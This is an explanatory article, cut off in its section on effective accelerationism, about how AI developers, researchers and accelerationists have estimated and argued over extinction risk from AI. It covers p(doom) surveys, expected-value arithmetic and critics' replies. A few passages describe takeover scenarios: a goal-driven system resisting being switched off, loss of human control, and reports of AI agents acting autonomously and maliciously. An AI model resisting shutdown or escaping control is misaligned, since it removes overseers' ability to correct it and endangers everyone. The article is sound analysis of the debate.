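# Accepting extinction risk for AI's benefits: what AI developers and accelerationists have said, and how critics answered

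## What it means to accept a risk of extinction

Some of the people who build, fund or promote advanced artificial intelligence have said publicly that it may kill everyone, and have continued their work. Many have estimated the probability, often at 10% or higher. A few have argued that the benefits of AI are worth the risk. These statements, made between 2015 and the end of 2026, have provoked a dispute about how much risk it is reasonable to take for a better future, and about whether a handful of companies may take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

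In September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger leads the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping humans in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are at nearly all mental tasks. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote this weeks before a sale of shares that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. He was backing a colleague who had resigned over the danger, but he remained head of his own team. Neither his estimate nor his decision to keep working shows that he considers a one-in-ten chance of extinction acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits.

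### What a p(doom) measures

Researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. This usually means either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, but some speakers mean only literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The choice of definition can affect the estimate more than a difference of opinion does. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in April 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, and a headline could accurately have reported either number as his p(doom).

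The size of the risk also depends on the period, and Hubinger's figure covers ten years. If the danger stayed the same in every later decade, 10% per decade would come to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the danger would probably change, since the worry centres on the years in which superintelligence arrives, and the ten-year figure may already be most of the total. The figure alone is not enough to tell how much risk remains after the first decade.

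Many estimates also depend on a condition that people tend to omit when they repeat them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and named no time horizon; elsewhere he gave that figure on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, provided that no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. Williams's overall estimate could still be lower than Irving's. If he thought a slowdown was as likely as not, and put the risk with a slowdown at 10%, his overall estimate would be 40% (half of 70% plus half of 10%), which is lower than Irving's if Irving thinks superintelligence is sure to come.

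These probabilities are not based on any record of past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In June 2024 he explained that his independent impression was above 50%, and that he arrived at the lower range by allowing for other people's views. So a speaker who says 10% and another who says 20% may not actually disagree. But someone who says 10% does disagree, on any definition of doom, with Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

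### What AI researchers estimate

The most quoted figures for the field at large are a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey, run in the fall of 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues. They were randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the 5% and 14.4% come from the 655 who were asked about the next 100 years. Another 1,321, who were given no time limit, gave the same median and a mean of 16.2%. The means are far higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the question without a time limit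 ran from 0% to 70%.

The remaining 661 researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than the catastrophe from all causes. Yet the median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the narrower wording doubled the median when it should have lowered it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI shifted by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included example odds of rare events.

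Critics have also questioned the survey's sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons, and reported the complaint that such speculation distracts from harms AI already causes. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to do so. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median. This is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the result, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise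 found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the central ideas of AI safety.

No later survey has quite replaced the 2023 figures. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but still lists the results as "coming soon". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that a University College London team ran in the summer of 2024. The team deliberately asked for no probabilities, because it thought such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. When asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3% of respondents named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. About 87% thought that the benefits outweighed the risks or balanced them. AI Impacts objects that the response rate was only 4%. (O'Donovan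 and colleagues give 7.6%, but they count every survey that someone started.) Even if the 3% figure is accurate, it does not refute the earlier median, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

More recent surveys asked different questions of different groups. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, while 38% had preferred faster progress. The questions are too different to show a trend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much a result depends on who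 is asked. In this poll at Harvard University, which used a question adapted from the 2023 survey, the self-selected audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event.

In a 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A person's p(doom) alone is therefore weak evidence of whether they want to go ahead with superhuman AI.

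### Four kinds of statement

Public statements differ in how much the speaker has committed to. The least committal is a *bare estimate*, a probability from someone who is not building the technology, such as Hinton's 10–20%. A *builder's estimate* is a probability from someone who keeps developing AI. Hubinger gave one, as have Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with figures of up to 20% and 25% respectively.

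An *explicit trade* is a claim that the benefits outweigh the risk. Anyone who makes it must have an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this threshold the "Faust parameter". Finally, *acceptance of replacement* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. People who hold this view, called successionists, can assign a high probability to human extinction without regarding it as a loss.

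An AI builder's estimate of extinction risk is not an explicit trade of that risk for AI's benefits, though critics often treat it as one. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He evidently does not think the benefits justify that risk. People like him may keep working because of the race argument, the claim that others will build the technology anyway, so abstaining would not lower the risk. An engineer might believe that the risk is 25% if she stays out and 20% if she takes part. She can find both figures intolerable and still take part, because staying out would not eliminate the risk.

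Many insiders seem to see their position in roughly this way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. People who were content to take the risk would have little reason to ask for a way to slow down. This doesn't make the engineer's reasoning sound. She may overrate her own influence, and her salary and shares give her a motive to do so. But a critic can show that she accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits only if she says so, or at least says that she would go ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop.

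### The break-even rule

An explicit trade can be checked with a little arithmetic. Let p be the probability that building AI ends in extinction, A the value of the future if AI arrives and humanity survives, and B the value of the future if nobody ever builds it. Give extinction a value of zero. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so going ahead is worth (1 − p) × A + p × 0. It beats never building when

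(1 − p) × A > B, or equivalently A / B > 1 / (1 − p).

| Probability of extinction | The future with AI must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times the future without it |
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 25% | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Rearranging the rule gives the acceptable-risk threshold, 1 − B/A. Someone who expects AI to make the future twice as good should accept any risk below 50%, and someone who expects a tenfold improvement should accept any risk below 90%. Most people will feel that something is wrong with these results. The problem lies in what a person must decide before putting numbers into the formula, not in the algebra.

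Assigning extinction a value of zero is itself a choice. A successionist gives the world after humanity some positive value, and if that value is as great as A, no extinction risk p is too high. A future in which humans survive under the permanent control of something hostile might be worse than zero, which would raise the required ratio. The rule also assumes a single chooser and doesn't account for whether the other people at risk have agreed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* raised this issue in June 2025 by asking readers whether they would board a plane with a one-in-ten or one-in-five chance of crashing, and then whether they would build one and let others board.

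The values A and B are also not sums of money. Most people would rather have $50,000 for certain than toss a coin for $100,000 or nothing, although the expected gain is the same. This is called risk aversion, and it is usually explained by the second $50,000 doing less for a person than the first. The same applies to any wealth that AI might bring. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of income adds a tenth of today's value to a life. To make up for a 20% risk, income would then have to double two and a half times, to nearly six times today's level. To make up for a 50% risk, it would have to double ten times, to about a thousand times today's level. Extra years of healthy life may not lose their value so quickly, so the hope of curing disease and ageing can justify a risk that the hope of wealth cannot. Some people are also averse to staking everything on one gamble, even after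 they have counted the values correctly, and they will want a larger benefit than the table shows.

Which lives to count in A and B is a question of moral philosophy. On a person-affecting view, a choice is judged by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. Extinction would then deprive about eight billion people of the rest of their lives, but later generations are not counted, because whether they exist depends on the choice. On an impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count too, and extinction would prevent all of them. Even so, the impersonal view may not be the more cautious of the two when the alternative is never building AI. If AI allowed a future with a thousand times as many good lives, the rule would permit a 99.9% risk of extinction.

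The two views differ most clearly when the alternative to going ahead now is going ahead later and more safely, rather than never. Suppose waiting would lower the risk from p to q, and a share d of the value would survive the delay. Going ahead now is better only if (1 − p) × A exceeds (1 − q) × d × A. Since A cancels, the size of the benefits is no longer a reason to hurry, and all that matters is how much the delay lowers the risk and how much value is lost by waiting. On the impersonal view almost none is lost, because ten years is a tiny part of a future that might last a million, so even a tiny reduction in risk justifies the delay.

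On the person-affecting view, delaying AI does real harm. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about 7.5% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. If living to see safe AI is so great a gain that a life without it counts for little in comparison, the better choice is the one that lets more people now alive reach it. At a 20% risk of extinction, going ahead now would let an expected 80% of them reach it. Waiting would raise that share to about 83% if it cut the risk to 10%, but lower it to about 79% if it cut the risk only to 15%.

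## 2015 to 2023: developers name the danger, found companies and give the first figures

### Altman and Hinton in 2015

In June 2015 Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice-president of engineering, interviewed Sam Altman on stage at Open Air, the company's conference. Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests small sums in very young companies. Speaking about the growing market for AI, he said, "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world ..." Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, published the quote the same day in a list of Altman's best remarks, alongside his tips on spotting good founders.

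Read as a forecast, Altman's sentence means that catastrophe is more likely than not. Reading it as a plan adds the claim that some years of good business make up for the catastrophe, which hardly anyone would defend. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the remark to be "at least partially in jest". She is surely right, since the joke depends on the companies being absurdly small beside the end of the world.

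His other comments on AI that day were serious. He said that in Barack Obama's place he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and he had recently invested in a company doing such research. At least one safety group took the remark as frankness from an ally. Galef (2015), writing in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was delighted. He noted that the sum was four orders of magnitude larger than the institute's own grant programme, and joked about running Altman-for-president ads.

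A few months earlier Altman had set out his views in two essays on his blog, both titled "Machine intelligence". He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to arrive but less likely to kill everyone. A machine might wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some goal of its own, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without ill will. Altman granted that AI could also solve many of humanity's serious problems, but thought this was "not the default case". If humans stopped being the fittest species and disappeared, he wrote, evolution would in some sense be working as designed. But he added that, as a human, he felt "we should fight it".

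Altman wanted governments to watch for groups training superhuman systems, require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, and pay for safety research. He also wanted the first superhuman system to have a built-in rule against harming humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew how to write one. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because a great deal would depend on the first such system. He thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

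In December 2015 Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly to avoid leaving AI to Google, whose co-founder Larry Page reportedly did not mind the thought of machines succeeding humans. A founder can consistently write that the good outcome is not the default and still start a laboratory that aims at superhuman AI, if he believes that someone will build it anyway and that his own laboratory would do so more safely. Altman's line about good guys and bad guys suggests that he already believed this.

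Hinton gave a different reason for carrying on. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation between Hinton, who then worked for Google, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London. Hinton did not expect AI to be achieved before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that people go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

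That same day, the audience had heard Demis Hassabis, the main founder of Google-owned DeepMind, make one of the usual arguments for developing AI. He described a plan to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else", with artificial scientists working on climate change, disease and poverty. Hinton did not cite these benefits in his answer, which suggests that researchers may press on without weighing benefits against risks. He was not accepting a risk of extinction either, since the harm he had in mind was oppression, and he thought it was decades away. But he also doubted that people could control an AI cleverer than themselves, because less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

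### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet

Amodei, who had joined OpenAI in 2016, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. He wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). In a later talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and his future co-founders had been among the first to recognize what is now called the scaling hypothesis, the idea that language models become far more capable as developers put more computing power into them. They concluded that developers must design such models for safety from the ground up (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*), not that nobody should build them.

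In 2022 Anthropic received about $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That January he had recorded an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. He agreed that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means ranking gambles only by their expected value.

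Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried specified that the two Earths must not interact, since humanity might have colonized the other one anyway, and wondered how anybody could know that the odds were real. With those points set aside, he accepted "the pure hypothetical". Cowen asked whether this would not "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence", referring to a paradox about a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff that hardly anyone would pay much to play. "Well, not necessarily," Bankman-Fried replied. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

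A single round passes the break-even rule. A 49% risk of losing everything requires a prize worth at least 1.96 times what the player already has (1 ÷ 0.51), and Cowen offered 2 times. But the chance of losing everything grows with each additional round.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths, if anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
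| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so a player who cares only about expected value never has a reason to stop. But the chance of surviving n rounds is 0.51ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so a player who never stops is virtually certain to lose everything. The gain in the last column comes entirely from the case where the player wins every round, which becomes less likely as the number of Earths grows. Bankman-Fried's "enormously valuable existence" is possible only for someone who decides in advance when to quit, and by his own principle he should always play one more round. He conceded that expected-value reasoning runs into problems with infinite quantities, but he did not apply the point to this game.

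The people on the second Earth would be new people, and nobody on the first would gain from their existence. On a person-affecting view, the players would be accepting a 49% chance of death in return for nothing, and even one round would be foolish. Bankman-Fried evidently took the impersonal view, which counts new lives as a gain. Earlier in the interview he had agreed with Cowen that it is cheaper to add new lives than to prolong existing ones, and he gave this as the reason research on life extension did not much attract him. Someone who would run the risk of AI in the hope of curing ageing is making a different bet, because people already alive could benefit.

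The game was imaginary and had nothing to do with AI, so it would be unfair to treat the investment in Anthropic as a round of it. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and when Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024, he described him as "willing to flip a coin" on the continued existence of life on Earth. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, set the judge's words beside the old transcript. Kaplan also observed that the customers' money Bankman-Fried had spent was not his to use. The Earth in Cowen's game was not his to use either, and the break-even rule does not account for that.

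### What the heads of the laboratories said in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few weeks later, Altman told StrictlyVC that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", and that this was important to say. In the short term he worried more about accidental misuse. Shin collected this and other anxious statements Altman made up to June 2023. That month, Altman said he lost the most sleep over the thought that OpenAI might already have "done something really bad" by launching ChatGPT. Altman, whose company many people thought had started the AI race, had also taken up the race argument. He had told ABC News that OpenAI would not be the only creator of this technology, and that others would leave out some of the safety limits it used.

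In 2015 Altman had said "probably", but this time he gave no indication of how likely the worst outcome was. "Lights-out" describes only how bad it would be, so nobody can work out from it what risk he was prepared to run.

On 30 May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories, signed the best-known document of that year, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Our Final Invention?* (2024), published in the Texas Orator, reports more than 350 signatories, among them Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu. The sentence was so short that people with very different plans could sign it. It gave no probability and did not call for anyone to stop, and a person can sincerely want to reduce a risk while continuing to create it. In March the Future of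 Life Institute had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and none of the three signed it.

That summer, on 10 July, an interviewer at a Fortune conference in Utah asked Amodei whether he was fundamentally an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Oreskovic reported that Amodei guessed things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He added that it was "incumbent on us" to prevent that. He had just sorted his worries into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones such as the misuse of models that are good at science, and a long-term fear that AI systems able to act in the world would become too autonomous to stop. He put the existential risks at the far end of the long-term group and advised the audience not to "freak out" about them yet.

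The better-known range of 10–25% comes from an interview with a software investor, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), released on 6 October. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All* (2023) quotes Amodei as giving the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He included harm from people and states misusing AI as well as from AI systems going wrong by themselves. Quoting the range as his probability that AI will kill everyone overstates what he said, because a collapse that left many survivors would also count. The step from 20% to 25% is not good evidence that he had grown more worried since July, because the July wording, "go wrong", is vaguer and may have meant something else. Two years later, in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he put the chance of things going "really, really badly"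 at 25%.

Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, and by late September Amazon and Google had brought in billions more. Amodei's figures are estimates by someone building the technology. If AI made the future a third better, that would on average offset even a 25% risk of extinction, and he may well have expected a far larger improvement. But he described the risk as a problem his company existed to solve, rather than as something the good outcome would compensate for.

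### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson put a number on the extinction risk he would accept for AI's benefits. Aaronson, best known for his work on quantum computing, was then working temporarily at OpenAI on safety measures such as a hidden watermark for AI-written text. Microsoft's new chatbot had just told a newspaper reporter that it loved him, and Aaronson was replying to people who had written to him to complain that OpenAI was gambling with humanity's future.

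There Aaronson defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to "all of humanity's greatest questions", as far as those questions have answers. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02". He named knowledge as the benefit and did not mention wealth or longer lives. He imagined an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It might also prove that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a solution is easy to check. Or it might find the quantum theory of gravity, explain what came before the Big Bang and help explain consciousness. He said he would not want the answers if the whole human race were to die immediately afterwards.

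Readers may find Aaronson's 2% threshold timid or monstrous, and either reaction can be consistent with the arithmetic. By the break-even rule, someone with this threshold thinks that answering every great question would make the future about 2% better, which is a modest claim. But a 2% chance of extinction also means an expected 160 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

An early commenter on the post pointed out that a threshold is useful only with an estimate of the risk to compare it with. The commenter didn't think anyone could reasonably put the risk below 0.3, in which case Aaronson should have opposed going on. Other readers mistook his 2% threshold for his p(doom). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson thought the probability was "merely" that. Aaronson replied in March, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that he had "never actually said as much". He then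 gave an estimate that was also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction.

He thought it at least as likely that the same race would play a central role in saving humanity. Even without counting AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. On balance he favoured continuing AI research, "with extreme caution, but proceeding". This argument does not depend on the Faust parameter. If the risk from everything else is 10%, and AI adds two percentage points but removes three, humanity is safer with AI than without it, and even someone who would accept no extra risk for the sake of knowledge should want it built. But a small change in either estimate of AI's effect would reverse the conclusion.

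In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, Aaronson explained that his rough 2% estimate was the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends in the rationalist community would consider sane, and about 0.1%, which all his other friends would. (The geometric mean is the square root of the product, here about 2.2%.) He wrote that this ensured both camps would sneer at him equally. The estimate covered only the classic scenario in which a superintelligent AI pursues some pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and kills everyone in the process. He gave a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI is one cause among several.

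Aaronson had other reasons for wanting to go on. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He thought the public would soon stop listening to experts who treated every rude chatbot as a dangerous failure, and that a ban would need government force, as the war on drugs does. He thought constantly about the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, whose supporters felt sure they were saving the world and, in his view, drove it to burn more fossil fuels. Altman had used the same example at the Airbnb conference, where he said that people fear a dramatic meltdown more than the slow damage done by a coal plant next door. The comparison gives some reason not to count only the risks of acting, but it is weaker when the risk is extinction. Survivors of a meltdown can compare its deaths with those caused by coal and change course,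 while extinction would leave nobody to do so. ChatGPT's clean record in early 2023 is also little evidence about the safety of the far more powerful systems that worried his critics.

When the letter asking for a pause appeared, Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that the story leading from the next training run to the death of his children still had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. He could just as easily imagine a story in which AI saved the world. He had not signed the letter, but he wondered whether that was the greatest mistake of his life and invited readers to change his mind. In *Quips are what I've got*, he admitted that he had no belief system for deciding whether AI progress should be paused. So his 0.02 is better read as an expression of how much he wants to know the answers than as a rule for governments or companies. In his posts of March and December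 2023, he refined the estimate of the risk but did not withdraw the threshold.

One of those answers arrived in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language whose software checks each logical step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. P versus NP is still open. Superintelligence, which worries people most, is still to come, so it is too early to say that the gamble has paid off. But the proof does show how the gamble differs from a pact with the devil. Faust makes one bargain and gets everything, whereas AI developers release one model after another, each of which may bring a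 few more answers and a little more risk. Aaronson half foresaw this when he wrote that an AI able to destroy the world would, at some earlier point, at least be "really damned impressive". If so, people can have some of the answers before they run the worst of the risk, and they have to decide each time whether the next ones are worth it.

### A threshold for every release

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that the risk accumulates if developers apply the Faust parameter in this way. He reasons that if Altman considers a 2% risk of destroying the world acceptable for GPT-5, Altman will presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies will do the same for each new version of their own models. After "a few dozen releases", humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

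If each release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. That is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, so catastrophe becomes more likely than not at the 35th. This is Bankman-Fried's game with a lower risk in each round. Under the break-even rule, a developer could justify any release that made the future more than about 2.04% better, and could therefore justify each release in a series that would probably end in extinction.

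Häggström's calculation assumes that each release brings a fresh risk of the same size. If the models share the same design and safeguards, surviving the first twenty releases is some evidence that the next will be safe too, and the total risk is lower. But each generation is more capable than the last, which could raise the risk per release.

The objection also does not apply to what Aaronson wrote, because he defined his parameter as the risk he would accept in exchange for all the answers together. On that reading, 2% is the limit for all AI development. To keep 35 releases within it, developers would have to hold the risk of each below about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700. Companies would also have to share the limit, since five that each allowed themselves a total of 2% would expose the world to a risk of nearly 10%, so no company could keep to it by watching only its own models.

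Häggström declines to name a Faust parameter of his own, and complains in the same paper that nobody has asked the eight billion people concerned. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. But he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses and does not treat this as proof that such a risk is forbidden. He sees no need to settle the point, because he judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers must show that he is wrong before they release a model. If his estimate is right, the risk is at least five times what Aaronson would accept for the answers to everything.

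## 2022 to 2025: accelerationists who deny the risk and accelerationists who accept it

Häggström wants developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow it down. Their reasons are not very consistent with each other. Some think AI could not kill everyone, and some would not mind if it replaced humanity. Others accept that the danger is real but believe that waiting would cause more deaths. Critics tend to attack these views as a single position, and accelerationists have encouraged them to do so. For example, Marc Andreessen, who thinks the danger is imaginary, named the self-described post-humanist Beff Jezos among the patron saints of techno-optimism.

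### Andreessen and LeCun: no risk, so nothing to trade

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests heavily in AI. In June 2023 the firm published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution have primed them for it, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". If he is right, p in the break-even rule is zero, and any improvement justifies going ahead. Andreessen described developing AI as a moral obligation.

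But a machine can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program has no wish to survive, yet it defends its king in order to win. People who worry about superintelligence fear that a system with a badly chosen goal would similarly resist being switched off, because it could pursue the goal better if nobody could stop it. Andreessen did not answer this argument. Elsewhere in the essay he predicted that AI would be "the control layer for everything in the world", and software in that position could do enormous harm without any feelings about humanity. In September 2026 Axios reported recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, though it also cited that year's International AI Safety Report, which judged that existing systems could not make humanity lose control.

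Andreessen made a stronger argument when he asked for a testable hypothesis, what would falsify the fear of extinction, and how anyone would recognize a danger zone. This is a fair complaint about p(doom) figures. But he also named no observation that would change his own mind, and a probability of zero needs more support than one of 5%.

Andreessen also claimed that people who build AI while warning that it may kill everyone are boasting. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin", and told readers to watch what such builders do and ignore what they say. Vanity may explain a few striking statements, but it is a poor explanation of *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories wanted a way to slow their own companies down. Andreessen also said that professional AI safety researchers profit from alarm about AI as bootleggers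 profited from Prohibition. He invests in AI companies, so the same reasoning would be grounds for discounting his optimism.

In October 2023 Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". 404 Media's reviewer accused him of fighting a straw man. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he had jumped the shark.

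"Murder" is an odd word for slowing AI development, since when a patient dies of cancer, people blame the cancer, and hardly anyone blames an official who slowed down research. But even if Andreessen's accounting is right, it must also include the lives that AI might end, as Fortune's writer pointed out. At a 1% risk of extinction, the expected toll is 80 million, which is more people than die of all causes in a year. Faster development avoids these expected deaths only if the risk is zero, so the charge of murder is no stronger than the argument about the toaster.

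Other executives have dismissed the danger by comparing AI with familiar technologies, as Lovely documents in *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in 2016 that people had developed planes before working on flight safety, and that nobody would have built a plane if safety had come first. Zuckerberg allows for accidents but assumes that someone will survive to investigate them.

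Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, was at a dinner where Zuckerberg tried to talk Elon Musk out of his fears. As Lovely recounts, the Facebook side argued that neural networks were still a long way from superintelligence. They said DeepMind's systems were good at games like Pong, and you could shut the game down as easily as a car. Musk replied that AI was improving so fast that it might become dangerous before anyone realized. Facebook's case was reasonable at the time, but it depended on the systems being weak, so every advance since has weakened it. Andreessen's case does not depend on the state of the technology, so it is more durable but also harder to test.

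LeCun has since left Facebook's parent company and founded AMI Labs. His claim that a nuclear holocaust is much more likely than AI doom is less reassuring than he may intend. If the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century were 10%, a risk ten times smaller would still be 1%, and governments have spent decades negotiating treaties to reduce the nuclear risk. Andreessen's firm, a16z, evidently stands by his essay. In January 2026 it re-released its 2023 interview *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, in which he explains why he thinks fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

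### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started on Twitter in the spring of 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first newsletter post, by a user called Swarthy, to 31 May. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes Beff Jezos introducing the movement that month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and by 2025 was running Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips.
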